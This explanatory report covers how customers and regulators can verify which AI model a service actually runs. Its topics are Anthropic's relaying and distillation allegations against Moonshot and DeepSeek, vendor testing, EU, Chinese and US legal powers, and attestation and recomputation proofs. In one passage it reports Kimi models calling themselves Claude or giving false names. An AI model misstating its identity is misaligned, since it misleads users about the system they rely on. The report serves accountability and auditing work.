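On September 10, 2026, Anthropic made allegations against two companies that develop their own models, including Moonshot AI. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot silently forwarded some requests for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers. Over ten days, it allegedly relayed almost 300,000 customer requests, the vast majority to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

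DeepSeek allegedly did the same more selectively, looking for signs that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode and relaying the requests of some of those users to Opus. Anthropic says both companies also saved exchanges with Claude to train their own models. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic prohibits it when companies do it covertly and without permission.

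Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) describes these as user inputs, but Anthropic gives them as the scale of the distillation campaigns. The figures do not measure how many customers received an answer from Claude.

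Anthropic discovered the relaying in traffic to its own service. It looked for irregular activity among its accounts, traced groups of them to particular companies, and could read the relayed requests. It does not describe testing Kimi's or DeepSeek's answers from outside, so fingerprinting seems to have played no part. Customers of Moonshot or DeepSeek could not have collected the evidence Anthropic had. Anthropic also competes with both companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the traffic to check its claims.

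Users had earlier noticed Kimi calling itself Claude. A China-US Focus commentary written before late April 2026 discussed this and quoted Claude's explanation that the cause was a configuration error or the prompt. The wrong name was weak evidence of relaying, because training on Claude's text could also have caused it, and Kimi K2.5 often gave a false name in Krishna and Jain's tests.

A style classifier would have had the same problem, because training can also pass on style. DeepSeek's alleged selection of users would have made an audit even harder. A tester who sent ordinary questions without a coding tool might never have reached Claude, however many they asked. A tester looking for a drop in quality might have found none, because the alleged substitute was one of the leading models.

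Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to an inquiry outside office hours, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called US officials' distillation accusations baseless in fact and in law. The ministry said this no later than September 9, the day before Anthropic's publication, so its rebuttal does not address the claim that customers received Claude's replies.

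China's internet regulator then opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. As of September 22, the regulator had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

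The reported inquiry concerns user data that may have reached Anthropic, not whether customers got the model they chose. Anthropic says the relayed requests included working passwords and internal company code. It says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying, although elsewhere it says the customers believed they were using Kimi.

In the same document, Anthropic alleges that some unofficial resellers save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them to companies that train models. A reseller could therefore pass every fingerprint test by serving the real Claude and still sell its customers' conversations without their consent.

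### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 turned out to be the base of Cursor's Composer 2. Soon after Composer 2 launched, a user on X posted a model identifier from the product's traffic that appeared to name Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

The identifier was a label, like a network server's banner, so reading it required no analysis of Composer 2's answers. Such labels can be wrong, but Cursor's admission confirmed this one. The case is therefore much firmer than the allegation against Moonshot and DeepSeek, which neither company has confirmed.

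Fingerprinting might not have settled it, because Cursor's own training could have changed the model's answers considerably, and even SetPrint misses most related models when it is set to raise few false alarms. A match also wouldn't have shown whether Composer 2 was a new product or just Kimi under another name, which was the point Cursor disputed.

### Checking the hosts of open models

Companies that host open models can serve the right weights and still give worse answers than the developer's own service. For instance, an agent depends on the model calling tools in an exact format, so it can break if the host's software misreads that format.

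After noticing differences between hosts of its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot released a public test called K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025. The test sends the same requests to Moonshot's official service and to each host. It compares when the model calls a tool and checks whether the calls follow the required format.

The first comparison uses an F1 score to measure how closely a host's decisions match the official service's. Suppose the official service calls a tool in 1,000 of 2,000 requests, and the host calls one in 900, including 800 of the same requests. Precision is 800 / 900, or 89 percent, and recall is 800 / 1,000, or 80 percent, which gives an F1 score of 84 percent. Because of sampling, two runs of the official service would also differ, so the tester needs to know how well they agree before interpreting the host's score.

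The second check is easier to interpret. If 90 of the host's 900 calls have a missing or misspelled field, a tenth of its calls may fail in the customer's application. Moonshot advised hosts to use suitable versions of the serving software and to force the output into the required format. Both measures fix faulty serving, which suggests that Moonshot did not regard dishonesty as the main cause.

A host with a low score is unsuitable for customers' agents, whether or not it serves the right model. A high score does not confirm the model's identity, because another capable model could also call tools correctly. A host that fails should get a chance to fix its software before anyone accuses it of substitution. The missing space in Zhu and colleagues' study was a similarly harmless fault.

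Moonshot's test also uses Moonshot's official service as the trusted reference. If Anthropic's allegation is true, a tester who collected Kimi reference samples from it during the relaying could have received some of Claude's answers. An honest host running the real Kimi weights might then have failed the comparison. A tester can avoid this risk with an open model by running the published weights, but with a closed model has to trust the developer's endpoint.

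## Legal powers and technical proof of which model is running

An outside tester can only infer which model is running, but a regulator may be able to require the company to say. Providers can also prove to their customers which model is running, using special hardware or records that someone else can check.

### What developers must document in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that develop general-purpose AI models, including large language models. According to *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, these companies must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. They must also give information about the model to downstream providers, the companies that build it into their own products. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence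 are exempt from both duties, unless the model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary guide to these duties, includes a form that sets out who may see each item:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
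| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models it was fine-tuned from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | No | No |

The second item would cover a case like Composer 2, if Cursor's further training made the company the provider of a modified general-purpose model. Cursor's users could still not have known about Kimi K2.5, because the code only encourages developers to consider publishing what they document.

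The form's evidence of authenticity comes closest to identifying a running model, but it may not prove much. For a downloadable model, the suggested evidence is a secure hash of the model's files. For an online service, it is the endpoint's web address, which stays the same when the provider loads different weights behind it.

Ordinary users receive none of these documents. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must learn from the start that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duties it lists do not include naming the model. In September 2026, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report by the news site heise cited in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

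### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for model developers, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three increasingly severe powers, starting with requests for information.

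The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Officials could therefore ask which weights an endpoint serves and when they last changed, if that matters for compliance. The developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to access the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model and the system's internal state while it runs, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs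 that would record the evaluators' access, which makes it harder for the developer to recognise their requests and treat them differently.

Evaluators with this much access hardly need statistical tests, because they can hash the weights on a server, compare the result with the hash of the developer's file, and read the router's settings.

These powers are of limited use against model substitution because they are meant for checking compliance with the Act or investigating systemic risks. The Act's model rules do not list selling one model under another's name as a breach, although doing so could make a developer's documentation false. A reseller that only forwards requests may not count as a model developer. EU consumer law, which bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, may address substitution more directly.

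Different rules apply to finished applications. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone now supervises most applications whose maker also developed the model, which would include ChatGPT. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data and question staff, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. They can also order a company to explain its system and to retain data. An order to retain data could preserve a router's records of which model answered each request, and no outside test can recover those records.

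A shop's chatbot that uses another company's model normally falls under a national authority instead. If that authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the model, the AI Office must provide any information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. A chatbot that handles refunds would probably not be high-risk, so the authority could not use this route. National supervision also started slowly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

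### China's registry and displayed model names

Chinese rules come closer to giving users the model's name. Providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file through their local cyberspace authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) distinguishes national filing for AI services from local registration for applications that call a model already on file. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications. Another 48 services and 46 applications followed in January and February 2026.

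In its announcements about the registry, the Cyberspace Administration also says that applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, prominently or on the product's details page. Older rules on recommendation systems and synthetic media also require some providers to file their algorithms (summarised in 解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

If an application displays its model's name, an outsider can test that specific claim, which is easier than choosing among every known model. But the name shows only what the company declared. If Moonshot did forward Kimi customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a correct filing number for Kimi would not have revealed it. One filing may also cover several versions of a model.

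Chinese regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage of a 2026 campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That total does not measure how often a displayed model name was wrong.

### US law on deceptive practices

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point, meaning one likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

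A service that sells GPT-5 and knowingly delivers a small open model would probably meet both conditions, since customers choose and pay for a model by name. The FTC does not have to prove the seller meant to deceive, so a provider whose router failed could also be liable. A provider that serves the named weights in 8-bit form has a better defence, because the change may make no practical difference to customers.

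Section 5 does not require an application to name its model. A company that advertises only "our AI assistant" makes no claim that a fingerprint could disprove, although omitting the model's name can be deceptive if the omission makes another statement misleading. In July 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement on manipulating AI systems' outputs, according to 植德律师事务所's newsletter.

The law is also useful only against sellers that officials can find. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran most of the resellers in the CISPA study.

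### Where outside tests could help a regulator

No authority seems to have used a model fingerprint as evidence in a public case. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24, 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about safety incidents, such as how many had happened and how the companies had changed their practices. The Chinese inquiry into Moonshot and DeepSeek followed Anthropic's analysis of its own traffic.

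An outside test could still help open a case. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its developer, and encourages them to attach evidence. A company whose endpoint changed without notice could include its test results, if it can connect the change to one of the developer's duties under the Act. Anyone can complain about the applications that the AI Office supervises exclusively.

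A test too unreliable to support a public accusation can be good enough to decide whom to question. In the earlier example, LLMmap flagged about 76 of 1,000 endpoints, more than a third of them wrongly. A regulator with legal power over all these providers could request records for just those 76 and use the records to clear the providers that were wrongly flagged.

Regulators could also use outside measurements to check a developer's documents. Companies that sign the EU's code promise to update their documentation for new versions and keep the old documents for ten years. A regulator could compare the dates of those updates with an independent record of the model's log-probabilities. A sudden shift in the log-probabilities with no matching update might only mean new hardware, but it would give officials a specific day to ask about.

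Tests may be most valuable after an inspection. Inspectors can collect reference samples from a machine whose weights they have checked, then later buy access through an ordinary account and compare the answers. Even for a closed model, they would not have to rely on the company under suspicion for reference samples. They would also need to record the system prompt and settings, because an innocent change to either could look like a model substitution.

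Demand for such checks is growing. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Its examples are computing use and test results, but the same argument applies to which model is running.

### Limits on outside auditors

Outside researchers have none of these powers, and a provider's terms may forbid the test. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have banned attempts to discover the underlying components of its services, including its models. It is debatable whether that ban covers comparing ordinary answers, but researchers who depend on their accounts may not want to take the risk, since the provider can suspend an account without going to court. Requests that test safeguards are especially likely to trigger the provider's abuse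 filters.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Both commitments are voluntary, and a dishonest reseller has a strong incentive to refuse them.

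Existing legal protection is narrower. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing or closing the researcher's account. It also covers only research into security flaws, and serving a cheaper model may not count as one.

Protection that requires researchers to give notice before a test would be of little use here, because a provider could serve the right model until the test ended.

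Employees can sometimes provide better evidence than any tester. For example, an engineer who configured the router knows which model it selects. The Commission's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to an AI company, including reports of violations that could endanger public trust.

### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which program and weights a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Nvidia has built this technology into its Hopper and Blackwell processors for AI. A typical check works as follows:

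1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected record.
3. The serving program calculates a hash of the model's weights as it loads them and adds that to the record too.
4. The customer's software sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the record, the random number and the public key of the encrypted connection.
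5. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. The random number shows that the report is new.
6. If everything matches, the customer sends the request through that connection.

The record works because software can add to it but cannot erase anything. If m is the current value, x is the hash of the next item and H is the hash function, the new value is:

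m′ = H(m, x)

Changing any item or the order of items changes the final value. An 8-bit version of a model has different weights and therefore a different hash, so attestation easily detects a substitution that most text-based tests miss.

The hash of the weights is only as reliable as the program that calculates it, because that program could be written to report the hash of one file and load another. Customers therefore need to know what the program does. Cai and colleagues write that the serving software should be open source and that customers need a way to obtain or verify the right hashes.

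Customers can calculate the hash of an open model from its published weights, but for a closed model they have to rely on a hash from the developer or an auditor. They can still confirm that today's weights are the same as last month's, or as those an auditor evaluated.

To measure the cost, Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without the protection:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without | With | Loss |
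|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider because it determines how many machines the provider needs. At that rate, a service that now uses 100 machines would need about 103. The test covered one small model on one processor, so the figure may differ for a large model that runs across many processors.

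The greater obstacle is that providers must choose to offer attestation. Apple offers it for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests. Apple publishes hashes of the servers' software, and a device sends data only to a server whose attested software matches a published hash.

### Cryptographic proofs and recomputation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from particular model weights without revealing them or relying on special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that ties the provider to one set of weights. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to the customer's input, give the stated result. Anyone can check the proof, and faking one is practically impossible.

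The proofs take a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The pass itself takes a fraction of a second. At that speed, a provider might prove a few disputed answers but could not prove every reply in a live chat.

Recomputation takes much less computing power. Someone with a trusted copy of the weights runs the model again on the same text and checks whether the results agree. The checker already has the whole answer, so they can process all its tokens together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. But rounding differs between machines, so the check has to allow small differences while still rejecting a different model.

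*TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a compressed record of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 3.4 kilobytes for a 400-token answer. Saving the layer's full vectors for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the checker used a different type of processor from the provider.

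*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) can work from the text alone if the provider and the checker use the same random seed. Sharing the seed removes most of the randomness that makes text-based tests slow.

In the earlier example, model P answers A 80 percent of the time and model Q 60 percent. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers A if the number is below the model's probability of A. With the same seed, P and Q give different answers only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens 20 percent of the time. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to Q, 2 percent of its answers will differ from those the checker calculates for P. Ignoring rounding, the checker has an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one mismatch in 80 answers. Without the shared seed, the tester needed about 2,500 answers.

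In tests, this version of *DiFR* separated 4-bit versions of models from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without requiring anything extra from the provider. A second version, which also uses compressed internal values, needed only two tokens.

Both methods require the provider's cooperation and a checker who has the weights. Customers can check open models themselves, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust an auditor or regulator with a copy of the weights.

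### What technical proof leaves open

A provider could attest one machine and send most requests to others. The check in step 6 prevents this for a customer who connects directly to the attested machine. But someone using a shop's chatbot connects to the shop and has to trust it to check the provider. The attested machine could sign every answer with a key that never leaves it, and the shop could pass the signature on to the user. A missing signature would then be suspicious, but even with a valid one, the shop could have changed the user's question.

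A matching hash of the weights also does not identify the other parts of the system around the model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and different safeguards, so the hash could not tell them apart. It also would not have revealed Fable 5's original hidden safeguard if Anthropic had applied it by changing the prompt. To cover such safeguards, the signed record would have to include the router, the guardrails and the system prompt. Providers may be reluctant to publish enough detail for customers to interpret that record, because the detail could help people get around the safeguards. An independent auditor could inspect these parts privately and publish only their hashes.

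Attestation depends on the hardware, and the provider usually controls the building that houses it. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret attestation keys, even from a fully updated machine, and use them to sign false reports. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks. A signed report cannot establish who can open the servers, so a customer who suspects the provider would also need other assurance, such as an on-site inspection.
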